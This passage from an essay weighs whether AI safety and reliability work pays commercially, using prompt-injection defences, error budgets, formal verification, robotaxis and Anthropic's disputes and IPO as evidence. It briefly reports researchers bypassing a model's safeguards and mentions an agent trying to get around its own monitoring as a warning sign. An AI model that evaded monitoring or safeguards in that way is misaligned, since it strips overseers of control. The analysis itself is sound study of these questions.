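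Whether a customer should accept this depends mostly on how much an attack would cost. Suppose a task costs 10 cents in compute and is worth $1 to the customer. CaMeL adds about 17.5 cents of compute and loses 7 cents' worth of completed tasks, so it costs an extra 24.5 cents per task. If a successful attack costs $1,000, CaMeL pays for itself when it prevents at least one successful attack per 4,000 tasks or so.

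Whether CaMeL is worth its cost also depends on how many attacks would succeed without it. If 23.6 percent would, CaMeL is justified when the agent meets a hostile page about once in 960 tasks. If ordinary defences have already cut the rate to 1 percent, the agent has to meet one about every 41 tasks, far more often than most people would. Cheap partial defences therefore reduce demand for expensive guarantees. A company that could lose $100,000 in an attack might still want CaMeL, because one hostile page in about 4,000 tasks would justify it.

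The guarantees don't cover everything. If an email contains a lie, the agent may repeat it in a summary, because that breaks no rule about actions. Someone also has to write and update the rules.

### Do buyers pay only to protect themselves?

If buyers care only about their own losses, protection from prompt injection should be much easier to sell than protection from jailbreaks. The market for security products fits this prediction fairly well. In September 2025, the network company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, which sells defences for companies' AI systems, for $180 million, and the security company CrowdStrike reportedly paid about $260 million for a similar business, Pangea. Forrester told companies using Fable that they would still need their own security, because Anthropic decides what its safeguards block. In December 2025, the research company Gartner advised businesses to block AI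 browsers for now, so poor security was probably costing browser makers some sales. There is no comparable market for chatbots that are better at refusing to help with nerve agents.

The dispute over Fable's records comes closest to a test, because the same customers faced two versions of one measure. In June, Anthropic held the records and received the warnings, and many customers objected. In September, it promised a system in which customers would do both, and its announcement included praise from banks, software companies and consultancies. One partner said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of the business where it couldn't before. Anthropic selected these comments, but they suggest that monitoring is easier to sell if customers control it.

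The customers may still have cared about other people's safety. A bank may be legally unable to let Anthropic keep its records, however much it worries about cyberattacks. They also welcomed a system that looks for attempts to develop biological weapons, although it came free with something they wanted.

Buyers don't always pay to protect themselves. Many people installed AI browsers despite public warnings, perhaps because they can't judge the risk or expect the attack to happen to somebody else. Developers include defences against prompt injection in the price of the model, and no published figures show how much a lower attack rate increases sales. A developer could measure this by offering some customers a safer but slower agent at different prices.

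Companies will sometimes pay to prevent jailbreaks too, if the chatbot carries their own name. The travel agency in Tsoy's example would pay for a model that strangers couldn't provoke into saying something embarrassing, because it wants to avoid ridicule and legal claims. A classifier for weapons questions adds very little protection against either.

In other cases, the developer pays to protect third parties, and failing to protect them becomes expensive for the developer only when a government steps in. According to media accounts summarised by Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards shortly after its release, obtained information about software vulnerabilities, and took their findings to the White House. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) records that Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos on 12 June, citing the US government,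 and restored Fable on 1 July.

Anthropic has not said what the June interruption cost. If Fable would have brought in $20 million a day, about a sixth of the company's average daily revenue that quarter, the 18-day interruption would have cost Anthropic $360 million in sales. That is nearly nine times what the newer classifiers would add to a $5 billion quarterly compute bill. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers could switch to an older Claude model.

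## Has reliability engineering paid for itself in software and self-driving cars?

A company notices within minutes when its website stops working, whereas a chatbot's developer may never learn that an answer helped someone commit a crime. Engineers who keep software running have therefore had decades of practice deciding how much failure is worth paying to prevent. Most of their work is not AI safety, but it gives unusually good evidence about when a company gains by preventing harm. The same question applies to self-driving cars, which are AI systems that can kill people.

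### How an error budget works

An error budget begins with a target for how often a service should work. Whatever the target leaves over is the amount of failure the service may have:

error budget = 1 − target

With a target of 99.9 percent, the budget is 0.1 percent. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for about 43 of them. Google engineers give the same figure in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. At 99.99 percent, the limit is about 4 minutes. A team that exceeds its budget has to stop releasing new features.

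Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because its services run in so many places that some part is nearly always working. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for a sample online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failed requests. If more fail, the team halts every change except urgent repairs and security fixes until the game is back within its target. The team must also investigate and write up the cause of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget.

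Freezing changes helps because they cause roughly 70 percent of outages, by Thurgood's figure. But a freeze does harm beyond the delay. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features in the meantime, the backlog reaches users all at once and things break. The company expects an unusually bad week after a freeze for Black Friday or New Year.

Google treats a service's reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because extra reliability can cost more than the revenue it adds. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook for reliability engineers, gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising its availability target from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would save 0.09 percent of requests, worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that. A service with $10 billion in revenue could spend up to $9 million on the same improvement.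 Each further improvement can cost 100 times as much as the last, while users stop noticing the difference because their own phones and networks fail more often than Google does.

The $900 estimate doesn't account for customers who lose patience and leave. It also counts all failures equally, though Google's engineers don't always do that. They can fix a contacts app while it runs if it sometimes fails to show a profile picture, but if it shows one person's private contacts to someone else, they think it's right to take the whole service down while they fix it.

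### Why product teams accept a rule that slows them

Companies tend to reward developers for shipping features and reliability engineers for preventing outages, so the two groups argue about testing and release dates. Without an agreed reliability target, the outcome depends on who negotiates better. With an error budget, product managers set the target in advance and a monitoring system measures whether the service meets it.

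In return, developers can release what they like, within reason, while there is error budget left, and reliability staff have little ground to object. When the budget is nearly gone, developers themselves ask for more testing, because another outage would delay their launch. Google concedes that this depends on the reliability team having real authority to stop a launch.

Product managers can also loosen the reliability target if it slows them too much. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because new features mattered more. An outage in Google's office software stopped customers' work and could oblige Google to pay contractual penalties. An error budget therefore enforces only as much reliability as the business wants. It settles a dispute between colleagues who all want the product to succeed, but if applied to AI research, it would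 not by itself make a company protect outsiders.

Google's guides to reliability engineering explain the method well but don't compare the profits of services that use it with those of services that don't. The best evidence that the method pays is that Google kept using it when nobody outside the company required it.

### Android became safer and faster to develop

An error budget trades speed for reliability, but some safety measures have improved both. Much of Android, Google's operating system for phones, is written in C and C++, programming languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Attackers exploit such mistakes to take over devices. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler that checks code before it runs and rejects most code that could make these mistakes.

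Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust, while leaving most of the old code alone. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, against 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single vulnerability, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. That is a very small sample, but even with five more undetected vulnerabilities, the density would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than for C and C++. People have also had longer to find the flaws in the older code, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

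The safer language also saved developers time. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. When a change is withdrawn, somebody has to find out what went wrong and redo the work, and other teams may have to wait.

These comparisons are better than most because they cover changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But Google did not assign the languages at random, and teams may have chosen Rust for work that was easier to start from scratch. Vander Stoep gives no dollar value for the time saved or the cost of learning Rust.

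Rust probably paid for itself at Google, though a manager looking only one year ahead might have missed this. Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep tentatively attributes the growth to the team's increasing experience. Google had adopted Rust for security, and he calls its effect on delivery the biggest surprise. That gain does not count as an alignment windfall because Google did not expect it.

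### Amazon's verified software

Testing checks a program on example inputs, whereas formal verification proves something about every input the program could receive. Engineers write a specification, which describes exactly what the program should do, and a computer checks their mathematical proof that the code matches it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, used formal verification, or mathematical proof that code meets its specification, for the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its services. The engine makes more than a billion decisions a second, and a mistake could expose customers' data or lock them out. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that engineers had become reluctant to change the old version, even to make it faster. The engineers spent four years building a replacement, with about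 five lines of specification and proof for every line of working code.

The specification could have been wrong, because the old engine had many undocumented quirks. The team therefore ran both engines side by side on real requests throughout 2023 and corrected the differences. By the eighth version, the new engine matched the old one on a quadrillion decisions. Amazon deployed it in 2024 without incident.

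Chakarov and colleagues report that the new engine is three times as fast. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* gives a smaller gain, 50 percent, without explaining the difference. In both accounts, the proofs made engineers more willing to change the code, because they could remove redundant work and rerun the proofs to confirm that the engine still made the same decisions. Some of the gain may have come from rewriting old code, since an unverified rewrite might have been faster too. But Amazon says it would not have dared to make such changes without proofs.

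The savings in computing power may or may not have covered the project's cost. Suppose ten engineers worked for four years at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $20 million. If the old engine took 10 microseconds per decision and a processor core costs $200 a year, a threefold speed-up saves about 6,700 cores, or $1.3 million a year, and the project pays for itself in 15 years. If each decision took 100 microseconds, it pays for itself in 18 months. All of these inputs are guesses except the speed-up and the number of decisions. The estimate also leaves out the largest possible benefit, avoiding a serious security failure at a company that sells security to its customers.

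Amazon's storage service gives clearer evidence that reliability work can speed up development. Engineers used to update its index, which keeps track of where data is, only three or four times a year because a mistake would be so serious. After they wrote a formal specification, found a long-standing bug and proved that no others of its type remained, AWS could ship updates every one or two months. The company has an obvious interest in advertising this, but the account is plausible, because a proof can remove delays caused by fear of breaking something.

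### What surveys of software teams found

Google and Amazon were describing their own successes. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, has surveyed software teams at many companies for more than a decade. It measures speed, such as how often teams release changes, and stability, such as how many of those changes cause failures.

DORA has generally found that the fastest teams are also the most stable. In its 2019 report, the best group released changes 208 times as often as the worst, and its changes failed about a seventh as often. But in 2024, teams in the second-fastest of four groups had twice the failure rate of those in the third-fastest. The surveys rely on what people report about their own teams, and they don't show that reliability causes speed. Both could come from skilled staff and good tools, or from a habit of making small changes, which are easier to test and undo.

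The 2024 survey linked greater use of AI in coding to slightly slower delivery and a larger fall in stability. According to a summary in Sev's *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (2026), 90 percent of developers were using AI at work by 2025, and its use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. Working in small batches and keeping reliable ways to undo changes helped limit the damage.

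*AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), a talk on DORA's 2025 findings, treats code review as one of the bottlenecks. AI has made code much easier to write, but people still have to check it, and a team that measures only its output may not notice that the checking has got worse. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DORA report from May 2026 describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months after teams adopt AI. Managers who see that dip may be tempted to cut review time just when there is more code to review.

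### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification could take over some of this checking. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The AI's mistakes matter less in proofs than elsewhere because a proof checker, a small and well-tested program, rejects any invalid proof, and the AI can try again.

Until recently, proving software correct was too expensive for almost everyone. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls everything else. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At $200,000 per person-year, the labor would cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. A company might pay this for an aircraft's controls but not for an ordinary app.

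On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs in the libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the result has 900 times as many lines of proof as the seL4 operating-system kernel needed.

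The comparison makes the newer project look better than it should, because the seL4 team proved much more about its code. The team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs show only that certain test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so those programs could still give wrong answers.

The guarantee is narrow in other ways too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers only 239 points where existing tests feed data into the libraries, and only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The programs do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, whereas most phones use ARM and most servers use x86. In some cases Claude had to repair bugs before it could prove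 anything.

Other teams soon got past some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) presented a proof covering the complete behaviour of one x86 program running on Linux. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved important security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app, as it runs on ARM processors. These properties concern what an attacker can learn, so they are far closer to what Signal's users want than a guarantee that the app won't crash.

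The DeepMind proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust. If those are wrong, the proofs may prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and choosing assumptions have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but Amazon's year of side-by-side testing supports their argument.

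Cheaper proofs make more safety work profitable, but the profit may not go to whoever pays for the work. Thousands of companies can use an open-source library, usually without its maintainers charging them. Each company would benefit from a proof but would prefer that someone else produce it.

### What Cruise lost

Self-driving cars are a harsher test of the commercial value of safety than websites are. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2022 and expanding quickly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

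Cruise's staff met regulators the next day but did not tell them in words that the car had dragged her. They relied on a video, but a bad internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger and the misrepresentation. Cruise hired lawyers to investigate, and they later blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

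Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide that week and later recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Cruise's fines were small compared with the cost of delay. California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500, the federal road safety agency fined it $1.5 million, and it paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, for a total of about $2.1 million. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, or $225 million a month. At that rate, a month's delay cost GM about 100 times as much as all three fines.

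GM had spent most of the $10 billion before the October 2023 accident, so the whole sum should not be counted as the accident's cost. GM attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. It might have given up anyway. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, a year before the accident without any comparable scandal. But the suspension deprived Cruise of revenue and driving experience that could have justified further investment, while its main rival kept operating. Giving regulators a full and immediate account would have cost Cruise almost nothing. The software flaw might still have led to a suspension, but Cruise would have had a better chance of a short one.

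### What Waymo gained

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded more slowly. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

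The figure comes from Waymo and depends on which drivers are used for comparison, but there are enough injury crashes to make the comparison meaningful. Deaths are much harder to judge. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo had been carrying passengers for years before it approached that distance.

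Fewer crashes save Waymo money directly, since it operates the cars and can expect to pay when they are at fault. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance as Waymo's cars, and each would have cost the company $100,000, avoiding 820 of them would have saved it $82 million. That is about 0.5% of the $16 billion Waymo raised from investors in February 2026.

Passengers also seem willing to pay for the service. Obi, which compares taxi prices, found in spring 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some passengers may value safety, but others like the novelty or having the car to themselves. At $20 each, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. Alphabet, Waymo's owner, does not publish Waymo's profits separately, and the group of ventures that includes Waymo lost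 $4.4 billion in 2024. Waymo's safety work has therefore not visibly paid for itself yet, though it has clearly earned the company permission to keep operating.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while continuing to serve city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

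If a tenth of Waymo's rides needed a freeway and it lost them all, the pause in freeway service would cost about $1 million a week in sales. A company can bear that loss for months, and the loss gives Waymo a reason to fix the problem before it hurts anyone. Cruise could not pause only part of its service once regulators had stopped trusting what it told them.

### What AI safety often lacks

Reliability engineers can manage most failures because they happen often. The sample game can fail hundreds of times a month without missing its reliability target, so its team can see within days whether a change made things worse. A developer that fears its model will help with one biological attack in a decade has no comparable failures to count. The acceptable number of attacks is zero, but that doesn't help the developer decide how much to spend, and a release freeze after the first attack would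 come too late.

Many harms from AI are also hard to recognise. A monitoring system that detects whether a web page loaded can't reliably detect whether weeks of flattery made somebody ill. Such harms are hard to rule out by proof too, because a proof needs an exact specification. Amazon's engineers could write in a few lines that a rule denying access overrides any rule allowing it, and then prove that their engine followed this requirement, but nobody knows how to specify as exactly that a chatbot must never encourage a delusion.

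The failures also hurt different parties. Google loses revenue when its advertising system fails, and Waymo loses routes when its cars drive badly, but outsiders suffer most of the harm from a jailbroken chatbot. Invented facts are the AI failure most like an outage, because paying customers meet them often and can check them.

When accidents are rare, near misses can sometimes provide evidence about safety. Airlines have few crashes to learn from, so they investigate near misses, and California did much the same when it closed its freeways to Waymo before anyone was injured. AI developers could likewise count warning signs, such as an agent trying to get around its own monitoring, which would give them something frequent enough to measure. But a near miss costs a company nothing until a customer, an insurer or a regulator makes the company pay for it.

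## Does a reputation for safety bring in customers, staff and capital?

Safety work can earn money before any accident happens if people choose a company because they think it is careful. This income is R in the sum for a measure's net value, and Larkfield entered it as zero because the company had no idea how large it was. Anthropic is the best real test of whether a reputation for safety brings in money. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and it has promoted its concern about the dangers of AI ever since.

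### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a careful company can improve its whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a developer that adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. The practice attracts job candidates, and sometimes customers and journalists. Rivals notice what they are losing and copy the practice. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

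The main evidence Anthropic's chief executive gives comes from recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some particular practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing it from a few people. He doesn't name any of the practices or companies. New recruits may also overstate how much a practice mattered to them, because they have good reason to tell their chief executive that they admire his principles.

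In at least one public case, AI companies copied a competitor's safety policy. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But the British government had also asked leading developers for safety policies before its AI summit that November, so competition for staff was not the only pressure to publish them.

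If the theory is right, the first company to adopt a safety practice eventually loses its advantage. Suppose Larkfield adopts a practice that costs $1 million a year and wins customers worth $3 million a year in profit. It gains $2 million a year until its rivals copy the practice and win those customers back. After that, it loses $1 million a year. Larkfield may still keep the practice, because if it alone dropped it, it would lose $3 million in profit to save $1 million. Competition can therefore keep a safety measure in place after it stops being profitable for anyone, but only if candidates or customers can see the measure and care about it.

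Amodei admits that his strategy of staying ahead to influence rivals also speeds up the field. He also says Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though he gives no amounts. If he is right, some of its safety decisions did not pay off commercially, at least at the time.

### Recruiting and keeping staff

Outside data gives Amodei's recruiting claim some support. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. However, people also stay at a company whose shares are rising quickly, and DeepMind kept its staff almost as well.

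An advantage in hiring could be worth a lot. If 500 researchers each accepted $500,000 a year less than a rival would pay, their employer would save $250 million a year. No public figures show whether Anthropic's researchers accept less than rivals would pay.

Idealistic staff can also be expensive. Nolan reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. The charges used no cash, but without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter instead of a loss.

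### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, a dispute with the US government showed how Anthropic's principles could hurt it and how the public would respond. The company sold Claude to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits are a safety measure, though they restrict how customers use the model rather than change the model itself.

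Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) bases its history of the dispute on a later court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the supply-chain power was meant for threats like Chinese spying, not for contract disputes with American companies.

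Anthropic sued, and its executives estimated the damage in court filings. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates, some of which overlap.

| Business lost or at risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | "multiple billions" of dollars |
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year |
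| All expected recurring public-sector revenue | More than $500 million a year |
| Future sales through a partner that switched to a rival model | More than $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| A contract that one customer paused | $15 million |
| A contract that a financial technology company halved | $5 million |

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

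Anthropic had reason to stress the damage, because it wanted the court to act quickly, but it also had reason to calm its customers. A few days earlier, Amodei had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He was describing its legal scope, and customers outside that scope could still be alarmed. The contract cancellations and reductions are better evidence than the forecast of billions, because they had already happened.

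### What Anthropic gained from refusing

The refusal made Claude popular with the public. On 28 February it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had just signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune (2026) reported that angry users were posting guides on how to delete ChatGPT accounts and move to Claude. Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up during the following week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

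*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats this surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may fit better than critics had assumed. The timing makes that less certain. In EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson says that Claude was 42nd in the rankings on 8 February and in the top ten almost every day afterwards, so its rise began more than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials on 8 February that mocked ads in chatbots. It also made switching to Claude easier at the height of the dispute. A CNN report carried by the television station KQ2 says that Anthropic simplified importing conversations from other chatbots and extended a memory feature to free users.

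New sign-ups are worth little unless people pay. If seven million people signed up that week and 5 percent of them subscribed at $20 a month, the subscriptions would bring in $84 million a year, while Anthropic expected to lose $150 million a year in Defense Department contracts alone. About 9 percent would have to subscribe to cover that loss, and the users who didn't subscribe would still use compute. Some of the seven million would also have joined without the dispute.

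The new users may not have cared much about safety in general, either. Someone who objects to mass surveillance or dislikes the Trump administration could switch to Claude without wanting a model that refuses more requests. The surge shows that a public stand on a well-known political issue can attract consumers. It's much weaker evidence that they would reward less visible safety work, such as a better classifier.

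OpenAI's behaviour fits two opposite accounts of competition. It took the contract that Anthropic had refused to accept on the Pentagon's terms, as you would expect in a race to the bottom. But according to a headline linked by Bloomberg Government, OpenAI defended the deal as safer than Anthropic's, so it apparently thought its reputation was at stake.

### The litigation

The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the actions were retaliation that violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

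On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request when he wrote on 20 November.

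Even if Anthropic wins the litigation, some customers might not return. The company tells investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Do businesses choose Claude for its safety?

Anthropic's sales grew despite the dispute. Nolan gives its revenue as $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. The fastest recent growth came in the quarter after the Pentagon's designation. Sales might have grown faster without the designation, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's executives were wrong about the losses.

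The new consumers can explain little of this growth. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters. Subscriptions worth $84 million a year would add $21 million a quarter, or 0.3 percent of that increase. If reputation drove the growth, it must have done so mainly through business customers, and the court filings show that the dispute frightened some of them.

The quality of the models is a better explanation, and it is a large part of Mowshowitz's account of the third-quarter slowdown. Anthropic did worse that quarter than OpenAI, even though OpenAI was facing the lawsuits over ChatGPT. Anthropic's position against rival models had changed during those three months, while its reputation for safety probably hadn't changed much.

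Price reductions on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That was about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. If customers would pay extra for a careful supplier, Anthropic should be able to resist such cuts. It may still charge more than it could with a worse reputation, but any premium wasn't large enough to protect it from ordinary competition.

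The best-known surveys on this question come from investors. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, asked 600 American IT managers in 2024 why their companies changed AI models. "Security and safety" was the most common reason, at 46 percent, followed by price at 44 percent and performance at 42 percent. The safety category is too broad to help much, because a bank worried about leaking customer records would choose it without thinking about weapons or misaligned models. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders, only 11 percent had switched suppliers in the past year, and Menlo concluded that performance was the main reason companies changed models.

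A 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that isn't an investor in Anthropic, asked developers what would make them reject a technology. Security or privacy concerns came first, ahead of high prices. But the question covered all technology, not just AI, and again concerned risks to the buyer.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an academic survey of chatbot users, asked subscribers what they would do if the price rose 25 percent. Twenty percent of the 69 paying ChatGPT users and 22 percent of the 18 paying Claude users said they would switch to a competitor. If Claude's subscribers were paying for safety they couldn't get elsewhere, they should be less willing to leave than ChatGPT's. But the Claude figure represents only four people, and the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 48 percent.

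None of these surveys included a question about whether businesses would accept a less capable model from a developer that took more care over catastrophic risks. The available evidence suggests that businesses value protection for themselves and buy mostly on quality. A reputation for safety may still help a supplier win approval from a bank's lawyers when two models are about equally good.

### What investors bought

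In November 2026, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a lower total of $81.3 billion for the public sale, which leaves out extra shares the banks later bought. Even the lower total was a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

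In March, Wedbush analyst Dan Ives warned that the Pentagon's label might create difficulties for Anthropic (Estrada, 2026). Anthropic later priced its IPO above the range it had proposed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Most of the increase in the company's value since March tracked its sales. In March, Bloomberg Government put its value at $380 billion, about 19 times its annual revenue pace of almost $20 billion. The November valuation is about 22 times annual revenue of $68 billion, based on $17 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough because the $380 billion came from an earlier funding round, when sales were lower. But investors seem to have been paying for fast-growing sales, with no obvious premium for safety or discount for political trouble.

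The private buyers had other reasons to invest. They included Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing power, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. A supplier can want shares in such a customer whatever it thinks of the customer's safety record.

Investors accepted an unusual structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says the company must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. Outside shareholders therefore have little power to make Anthropic spend less or more on safety.

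Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay "real costs for safety". In his reading, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. The prospectus does discuss danger: as Nolan notes, about 94 of its 300 pages describe risks, and Anthropic warns that the technology could endanger humanity. But such warnings, like SpaceX's about Grok, help protect a company from lawsuits, whereas a promise to give up profits to reduce the danger might put investors off. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic did not expect such a promise to raise its share price.

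### The political cost of safety positions

Anthropic also warns investors that its opinions could provoke retaliation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company mentions investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It doesn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". It expects to continue its political work despite these risks.

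Visa decisions could undo part of Anthropic's recruiting advantage, because a foreign researcher who admires its principles cannot join its American offices without permission to work in the United States.

The Pentagon's designation shows that the risk is real, though not every government action against Anthropic is retaliation for its views. The company also lists an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, but CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI too.

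A different administration might reward the positions that led to retaliation. Safety rules for all developers could also hurt Anthropic less than its rivals, because it already does some of what the rules would require. For now, the losses in Anthropic's court filings are much easier to document than any such future gain.

### Does the reputation follow actual safety?

Reputation encourages safety only if safer companies get better reputations. Customers and investors cannot inspect a model's training or the company's internal monitoring, so they rely on what the company publishes. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90 percent of careful developers publish a reassuring risk report, but 70 percent of careless ones do too, reading one should raise the buyer's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

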